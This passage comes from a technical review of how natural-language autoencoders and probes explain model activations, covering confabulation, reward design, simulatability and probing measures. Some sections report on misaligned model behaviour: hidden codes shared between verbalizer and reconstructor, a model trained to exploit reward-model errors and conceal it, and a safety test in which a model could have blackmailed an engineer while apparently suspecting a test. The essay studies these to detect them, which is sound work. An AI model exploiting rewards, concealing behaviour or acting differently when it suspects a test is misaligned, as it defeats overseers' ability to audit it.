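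Anthropic has nonetheless come to rely more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

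Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that with further training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined. The rate stayed flat even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

### More useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that confabulation got worse. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges:

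- The utility judge sees only the explanation. It answers questions about the source text, picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
- The source-support judge sees the explanation and the source text. It splits the explanation into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
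- The writing judge sees only the explanation and counts defects, such as unfinished sentences, statements that conflict with each other, and repetition.

In one example, the source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation instead gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader can learn that the text is about someone's real name, but the source-support judge marks the names as contradicted and the writing judge flags them as conflicting with one another.

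Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into one index, each measured relative to its level after the warm start. During training, the correlation between FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated, so these correlations show that the explanations got worse in these respects while reconstruction improved, but not that one caused the other. It is also unclear why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims, though they studied different models and used a different judge, either of which could explain the difference.

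Meanwhile the explanations became more useful, and not only for identifying the topic. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability that the judge gave to the right answer after reading the right explanation by the probability it gave to that answer after reading the explanation of the other text. After the warm start, this ratio was typically about 1.8 to 3, depending on the model. Within a few hundred updates, it was 3.3 to 11.

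The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models show the same mixture. Between 76% and 93% of their checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the utility judge, using only the explanations, picked the true continuation 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Both figures can be true because the two tests measure different things. The general subject and style of a text may be enough to recognise its continuation, but in the other test every invented name counts as a failed claim. A reader who takes these explanations literally will form many false beliefs about the input, while one who has learned to ignore the names and rely on the theme will form far fewer.

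The source-support judge compares claims with the source text rather than with the activation, so it would also accept a lucky guess.

### What squared error can't see

Lek and colleagues argue that the reward itself overlooks some of the information in an explanation. Many different activations could lead the verbalizer to write the same text. Let H be one of these, chosen at random, and let u be the reconstructor's guess. Both have length 1, so

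‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 H·u = 2 − 2 H·u

Here H·u is the dot product, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The reconstructor has to make the same guess for every activation that fits the text, so what matters is the average error over all of them. This is

2 − 2 μ·u

where μ is the mean of those activations. However they are spread out, only their mean affects the result. The best guess points in the same direction as μ and has an average error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ.

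Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions average to zero, so the average error is 2 whatever the guess. East and west also average to zero, so the average error is still 2 if an explanation narrows the possibilities to those two. The explanation lets a reader rule out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

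If the explanation had narrowed the possibilities to north and east instead, the mean would have been (1/2, 1/2), with a length of about 0.71, and the average error would have fallen to 0.59. Both explanations double the probability of the true direction from 1/4 to 1/2, so they are equally informative, but only the second increases the reward.

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't establish how much real information goes unrewarded. Lek and colleagues chose four directions that cancel exactly. In a real activation with thousands of entries, most facts probably shift the mean at least a little.

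### Rewarding the probability of the activation

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for making the true activation more probable. In the four-direction example, the explanation "east or west" adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward because it doubles that probability.

Nobody can list all the activations that a real model might produce, so Lek and colleagues estimate the probability with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators:

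1. They add random noise to the activation.
2. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation and the explanation, and tries to work out what noise they added.
3. They estimate its total error across a range of noise levels, from almost no noise to almost nothing else.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when this total is lower.

If the true activation points east and the noise has pushed it towards the north-east, a reconstructor without an explanation has to hedge between east and north. The explanation "east or west" rules out north, so the reconstructor can make a better guess. Lek and colleagues show that the total error gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation, apart from a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation.

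This makes reconstruction much more like belief matching. The reconstructor now learns a probability distribution over the activations that might lie behind a text. If it learns this perfectly, the distribution follows from Bayes' rule and the verbalizer's habits, just as the listener's beliefs in the driving game follow from the speaker's habits. But these are beliefs about the activation rather than the input. They also belong to a model that trained alongside the verbalizer, so the two could still develop a code. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may also favour unsupported wording.

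They compared the two rewards on the same three models. The table gives results from late in training. All are percentages except writing defects, which are counted per explanation.

| Model | Reward | Questions about the source | True continuation | Model's behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Squared error | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
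| Qwen | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | Squared error | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus | Squared error | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produces fewer bad claims and fewer writing defects on every model. But the behaviour score is 2 points lower for Qwen and 4 points lower for Apertus, though it is 2.4 points higher for Gemma. The behaviour test has only 248 conversations, so differences of this size could be chance. The judge is also slightly worse at picking the continuation for Qwen and Apertus. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims fail the source-support test.

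The results also don't fit the theory especially well. The four-direction example is about information that squared error fails to reward, so one would expect Flow-NLA's explanations to be more informative. They were about equally informative and less often false, which the example gives no particular reason to expect.

The two methods differed in more than the reward. Flow-NLA's reconstructor also had a different warm start, and Flow-NLA used a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions for scoring. Lek and colleagues mention other differences in how they ran the models, and they don't attribute the improvement to the reward alone. They have shown that explanations can stay about as useful with much less confabulation.

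### Flipping one claim at a time

A reconstruction score applies to a whole explanation, but a reader usually wants to know whether to believe a particular claim. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tests claims individually. A language model changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and the reconstructor then tries again with the edited text. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the score:

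grounding of claim c = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

Here r measures how similar the reconstruction is to the original activation, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from a mismatched explanation and 1 is perfect. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if the drop is larger than a chosen threshold.

Each edit has to change only the intended claim. One editing model did this 68% of the time. Its other edits mostly rewrote too much, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The editing model that Dingeto settled on made 99% of its edits correctly.

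The test covered 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are probably too low. A related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses specific claims as often, the true share at the middle threshold is about 7.5%, which is still small.

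To find out what the score does depend on, Dingeto altered whole explanations. Paraphrasing them preserved 89% of the score, shuffling the words preserved 37%, and masking the content words, such as nouns and verbs, preserved only 4%. So the score depends mostly on the gist that the content words convey together, and hardly any specific claim matters by itself.

Dingeto also trained probes to read specific facts from the same activations, with little success, which suggests that most of these facts aren't there in an easily readable form. So the verbalizer probably isn't ignoring details it could have reported. If so, they rightly don't affect the score, and the verbalizer's mistake is to state them anyway, like the writer who guesses the value of C.

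The score is also poor at detecting lies because it has no penalty for single false claims. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small open model, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173. When an adversary could try many false words and keep the one that scored best, the drop was only 0.022.

### False words that work

Dingeto found a different problem in small transformers trained on template stories. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another wrong object lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor was using the word even though it was false. The verbalizer and reconstructor seem to have developed a private convention in which "mirror" carries information unrelated to mirrors.

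Such codes appeared in all five of the standard training runs. Dingeto then used an independent reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's explanations. The rate at which the score depended on the coded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims mattered as much as before. If the independent reconstructor were just less accurate overall, the score should have depended less on the true claims too.

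There is less evidence of codes in full-sized NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations of Claude's activations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The information is therefore probably not hidden in exact wording or word order. But a French translation of "mirror" still means a mirror, so these tests could miss a code that swaps one object for another. Such a code could arise in any NLA, because the reconstruction reward does nothing to tie words to their ordinary meanings.

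### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The rewarded measure went up, but a separate flip test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

The remedy that did work, RECAP, changes the target model. While the model trains, Dingeto attaches small linear predictors to one of its layers. Their job is to read chosen facts from the activation, such as where a story takes place. The whole system trains to minimise

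language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much the predictors matter. The model therefore learns to store the chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. A new NLA then trains on its activations in the usual way.

In the template stories, the new NLAs' explanations gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The model's predictions got only slightly worse, with its language-modelling loss rising by 0.001 nats.

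Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, where the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. Of the words the NLA listed as having appeared, 44% really had, compared with 6% for a model trained without the predictors. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, which Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero.

RECAP also loses part of reconstruction's appeal, because someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. It had no benefit for words outside the chosen set. A few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the improvement in readability, although applying the predictors' loss at every tenth step preserved most of it. Because RECAP works by changing what the model stores, it can't help an auditor explain the activations of a model that has already been trained.

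## Predicting what the model will do

Someone deciding whether to rely on a language model may not mind which facts an activation stores, as long as the explanation helps them anticipate what the model will do. Simulatability is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions of the model's behaviour. To measure it, a researcher collects predictions with and without the explanation and subtracts:

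simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because many outputs are easy to guess. If a reader can predict with 90% accuracy whether a chatbot will refuse users' requests from the requests alone, and explanations raise that accuracy to 92%, the explanations have added only 2 points.

In the three-bit model, which outputs A, a reader who sees no explanation guesses the output correctly half the time. The explanation "A is 1" raises this to 100%. "A is 1 and B is 1" does no better, because B doesn't affect the output. "A, B and C are all 1" also raises it to 100%, although belief matching gives this explanation the worst possible score.

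### When the explanation gives the answer away

An explanation can also help a reader predict the model's answer just by giving the answer away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions and write a sentence to justify each answer. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can predict the answer by matching "exhausted" to "exhaustion", without learning why the model preferred exhaustion to passing out.

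Hase and colleagues call this leakage. To correct for it, they use a small language model, T5-Base, as the reader:

1. T5 predicts each answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. T5 also predicts each answer from the question alone, and from the question and explanation together.
3. The researchers work out how much the explanations improve accuracy within the leaking group, and separately within the non-leaking group.
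4. The final score is the average of these two gains, with equal weight on each group.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise T5's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 50% to 40%. The plain gain is 18 points, but the corrected score is 7.5.

A good reason for a choice often makes the choice obvious, so leaking isn't a fault in itself. Measured with T5, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. At 97%, half of the corrected score depends on the remaining 3% of explanations, so a few unusual cases could change the score a lot.

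### Asking about other inputs

A simpler way to avoid leakage is to ask the reader about a different input. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and call the approach counterfactual simulatability. In one of the real cases they found, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find.

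To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues have a language model write several related questions. A reader then judges which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies nothing, and calculate two numbers from the rest:

precision = the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reader's prediction

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions

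Precision alone would favour an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question. Generality would be low in that case.

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't be the whole reason. An explanation can be sensible and factually correct, like the one about pork, and still be a poor guide to what the model will do. Both models are now old, but the lack of correlation probably depends less on the models tested than the precision figures do.

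This experiment didn't include predictions made without the explanations. A reader might have guessed many of GPT-4's answers anyway, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures this by testing both people and language models before and after they see an explanation.

### Choosing explanations for a particular reader

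Readers come to an explanation with beliefs about how the model will behave, and these can be wrong in predictable ways. Bayesian Teaching is a method of choosing explanations that includes an explicit model of the reader's beliefs. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula:

P_T(e | θ) = P_L(θ | e) × P(e) / Σ P_L(θ | e′) × P(e′)

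Here θ is the conclusion the reader should reach, such as "the model will output 1", and e is a possible explanation. P_L(θ | e) is the posterior probability that a simulated reader, the learner, assigns to θ after receiving e. P(e) encodes any prior preference among explanations, such as for short ones. The sum runs over all candidate explanations, and P_T(e | θ) is the probability that the teacher chooses e.

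For the three-bit model, suppose the learner is the literal listener and θ is "the output is 1". The learner's posterior for θ is 1 after "A is 1", "A is 1 and B is 1" or "A, B and C are all 1", and 0 after "A is 0 and B is 0". If the teacher has no prior preference, it chooses each of the first three explanations a third of the time and never chooses the last. A teacher that preferred short explanations would choose "A is 1" more often.

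Like belief matching, this method judges an explanation by the reader's posterior. But in this example the posterior is about the model's output rather than its input, so the teacher has no reason to avoid a false claim about C. The teacher will also choose explanations that confuse real readers if they draw different conclusions than the simulated learner does.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on people. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, and had to predict which label an image classifier had chosen. One photograph showed a barn, but the classifier had chosen "flagpole".

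Some participants also saw four example images, two for each label. The researchers selected these so that a simulated learner who saw only those examples would probably make the same choice as the classifier. These participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. On the barn photograph, the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building.

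Each participant made 150 predictions, and the classifier was wrong on 100 of the images. The table compares 76 participants who had no explanations with 66 who had both examples and maps:

| Images | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The low score for spotting errors fits what Yang and colleagues call belief projection, people's habit of expecting the system to judge as they do. A participant who recognised every object and always expected the classifier to agree would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors. Further evidence of projection is that participants predicted the classifier's correct answers better and its errors worse when a pair of categories was familiar.

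The explanations reduced belief projection, but part of their effect was to make people expect more errors in general, even on images the classifier got right. Without explanations, participants expected the right label for 85% of the images the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a difference of 18 points. With explanations, the figures were 79% and 56%, a difference of 23 points, so participants also became slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

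More suspicion helps when the classifier gets two-thirds of the images wrong. If the same rates applied to a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the overall accuracy of people's predictions from 80% to 75%. A change in simulatability therefore depends on the mix of correct and incorrect cases as well as on the explanation.

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tried similar explanations on seven radiology residents and a medical student. After seeing the explanations, the participants predicted whether an AI system had detected a collapsed lung in each of eight X-rays. The system was wrong on half of them, and participants correctly predicted an average of six of its eight decisions. They made no predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. But their predictions tracked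 the system's decisions even after the researchers accounted for the participants' own diagnoses.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied counterfactual simulatability to tools that read activations, including NLAs. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on NLAs. They built a system called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and then investigates the cause:

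1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, typically in 10 to 15 ways. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
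4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function adds "min" to a random number below "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in one of 30 answers.

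Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a reader can judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They omit the cases in between, where sampling noise could affect the label. The false claims are usually plausible, because Opus chose those edits as worth testing.

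The reader in the main experiment is another model, Claude Opus 4.8. It sees the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it has nothing else to go on. In the other conditions, it can call one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- An NLA describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
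- A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into a small number of features from a fixed dictionary. The reader sees a short description of each of the most active features.

The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other models also taking the role of reader:

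| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any reader's predictions, and two of the tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers allowed more tool calls, showed more tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. None of these changes helped, and neither did studying Qwen3-8B instead.

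The readers did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually deciding that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

In one of the failures, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about generating examples of famous streamers. Since xqc is a famous streamer, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would have no effect. Gemma's activations may well have represented xqc as a famous streamer, but that wasn't why it used the name.

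The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The NLA explanations that Opus requested stated outright that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Applying the NLA to every token raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the conversation.

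### Auditing a misaligned model

NLAs did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

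The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use other tools that varied by condition. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

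In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the response. The explanations described the habit as an instance of a known bias in reward models. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found, but they helped auditors connect those habits to their common cause. NLAs also raised the win rate of auditors with search access to all the training data, who mostly looked in the later stages. They didn't help auditors who could search only the first-stage documents, where a query such as "reward model" turns up the fictional study almost immediately.

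The NLA's training data didn't include those documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had some knowledge of them from the beginning. What it wrote about the study could have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. An NLA for a later layer provides some evidence against this. It also started as a copy of the misaligned model, but it mentioned only specific biases and not reward models. That fits earlier research that found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the model but not in later layers.

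### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues argue that deliberately implanted behaviour is unusually easy for these tools to reveal. The narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If a recipe request produces explanations about reward models, an auditor can see at once that something is odd. In the Gemma example, by contrast, the cause was the pair of names "max" and "min", which were visible in the prompt. The reader already knew that Gemma had processed those names and needed to know whether they mattered.

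This account fits both experiments. It explains why NLAs helped auditors find a hidden common cause but not more habits, since auditors can find habits by talking to the model. If the account is correct, the auditing result may not carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

The researchers also consider whether an activation contains the causal information at all. In the three-bit model, it doesn't. The activation for the input 110 is (1, 1), and would be the same if the model output B instead of A. The difference is in what the model does with the activation afterwards, so a reader couldn't learn which bit to change from even a perfect description of (1, 1). Activations in a language model may contain more clues, which better tools could extract. We can't determine from the CHIVE results which of these explanations is right.

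The tasks also differ in that an auditor has to come up with a hypothesis, while a CHIVE reader judges whether a given one is true. Supporters of NLAs could say that the strength of NLAs is in suggesting hypotheses. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours that the NLA paper had explained and asked older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One of these causes was the faulty training examples that made Opus 4.6 reply in Russian.

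That weakens the case that NLAs were necessary for those discoveries, but the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included the most telling details. An investigator with a list of three guesses also has to work out which one is right, and an NLA could help with that even if it doesn't state causes outright.

### Where prediction and explanation come apart

Measuring improvement over a baseline prevents an explanation from getting credit for what the reader already knew. But a true explanation also gets no credit if the reader could have predicted just as well without it. In the CHIVE experiment, the readers were much more capable than Gemma and could study the whole conversation. Their failure to improve shows that the NLA's explanations added nothing useful for these predictions, but not that the explanations were false.

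In another of the paper's experiments, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. So a model can use general knowledge about itself to make good predictions, without special access to its own activations.

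The same explanation can help one reader and harm another. When researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, the explanations helped weak readers to judge claims but made strong readers less accurate. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so relying on them hurt readers whose own judgement was better.

The choice of questions also matters. Anyone who can run the model can try an edit and see what it does, so Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

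If Opus would have behaved the same way without that suspicion, reporting it doesn't help a reader predict what Opus did. The suspicion may still matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the test. If it did influence Opus, mentioning it might improve the explanation's score on questions about a more realistic version of the scenario. But some stored information never affects the output. In the three-bit model, changing B never changes the answer, so reporting B can't improve an explanation's score on any set of questions about the model's behaviour.

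## Testing what a probe can decode

A probe can find B in the three-bit model's activation, even though B never affects the model's output. In probing, an interpretation is right if a probe can decode from the activation what the interpretation says is there. If someone says that an activation records whether a text is a recipe, a probe, which is a small model trained on such activations, should be able to tell recipes from other texts.

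The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

q(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To train a probe for recipes, a researcher would:

1. Collect several thousand texts and label each one as a recipe or not.
2. Run the language model on them and record an activation for each text.
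3. Adjust w and b to lower the log loss, which is the average of −log q(true label).
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

In the three-bit model, linear probes can read A and B perfectly, but no probe can predict C better than chance. The explanation "A, B and C are all 1" fails because of its claim about C, and "A is 0 and B is 0" fails because the probes read both bits as 1. "A is 1" passes even though it omits B, because the researcher tests only the claims an explanation makes.

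### Random labels

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word.

For comparison they made a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "dog" happens to get the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang define

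selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo had already sorted words by part of speech.

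Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be more accurate on the first layer just because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

The weakness of this method is that the control task isn't independent of the activation. Activations usually contain enough information to identify the word, and a probe can use that information to look up a memorised tag. This problem affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used a language model as the probe. The probe scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

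A control is more convincing when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

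### Counting the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits. That is 1 bit at 50% and only 0.15 bits at 90%. But Bob needs the probe too, so

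description length = bits for the labels + bits for the probe

Alice can also avoid sending the probe. She sends a first block of labels without compression, and both train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to compress the next block, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this for each later block. If a simple pattern links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

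Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the description length was longer for the random tags (267 kilobits) than for the real ones (163 kilobits). Of ten versions of the probe, eight ranked the two tasks in the wrong order by accuracy, but none did by description length.

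### Information that a probe can use

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the preference for simple probes. They argue that if the aim is to estimate how much information an activation carries about a property, the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain as much information about any property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could then recover the sentence from the vectors and do the whole task itself, so we could learn nothing from its success about what the language model had done.

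It therefore makes sense to limit the probe, as long as the limit is explicit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by choosing a class of predictors, V. They define the V-information that h carries about a property y as

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

H_V(y | h) is the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can achieve using h, and H_V(y) is the lowest they can achieve without it. If V includes every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting it creates usable information, although processing can't create Shannon information.

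For a smaller example, let y be whether A and B differ in the three-bit model. The activation determines y, so it carries 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But a linear probe's totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) always add up to the same number as its totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it can't give the first pair a higher average total than the second. It minimizes log loss by answering 50% every time, which makes the V-information zero for linear probes. For a class that includes small neural networks, the V-information is 1 bit.

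The two figures are equally correct, so anyone who reports that "the activation encodes whether A and B differ" has to specify the class of probe.

V-information also assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in the class, which may take more data than anyone has. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure what an agent with particular prior beliefs can extract after seeing a particular set of training examples:

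Bayesian mutual information = agent's expected log loss without h − agent's expected log loss with h

Bayesian mutual information can be negative. In an example adapted from one of theirs, an agent has seen no data and believes that C matches the activation A two-thirds of the time. In fact, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is. Without seeing A, the agent gives each value of C a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit. After seeing A, it gives the true value a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, which raises the expected loss to 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits.

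V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the class of predictors to include some that ignore the activation. Under suitable conditions, the two measures converge as the agent sees more data, but with little data they can differ a lot. When Pimentel and Cotterell probed for grammatical relations with few examples, activations from the language model BERT made predictions worse because the probe overfitted.

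### A posterior for a single question

After training on log loss, a probe's output is a posterior for one property of the input. The corresponding target posterior, p(y | h), comes from adding up the target posterior over all the inputs that have the property. Pimentel and colleagues derive the relationship between the two:

expected log loss = H(y | h) + average over h of KL(p(y | h) ‖ q(y | h))

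H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of the activation. The other term is the KL divergence used in the belief-matching score. For the agent who expects C to match A, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and the divergence is 0.085 bits, so the loss is 1.085 bits.

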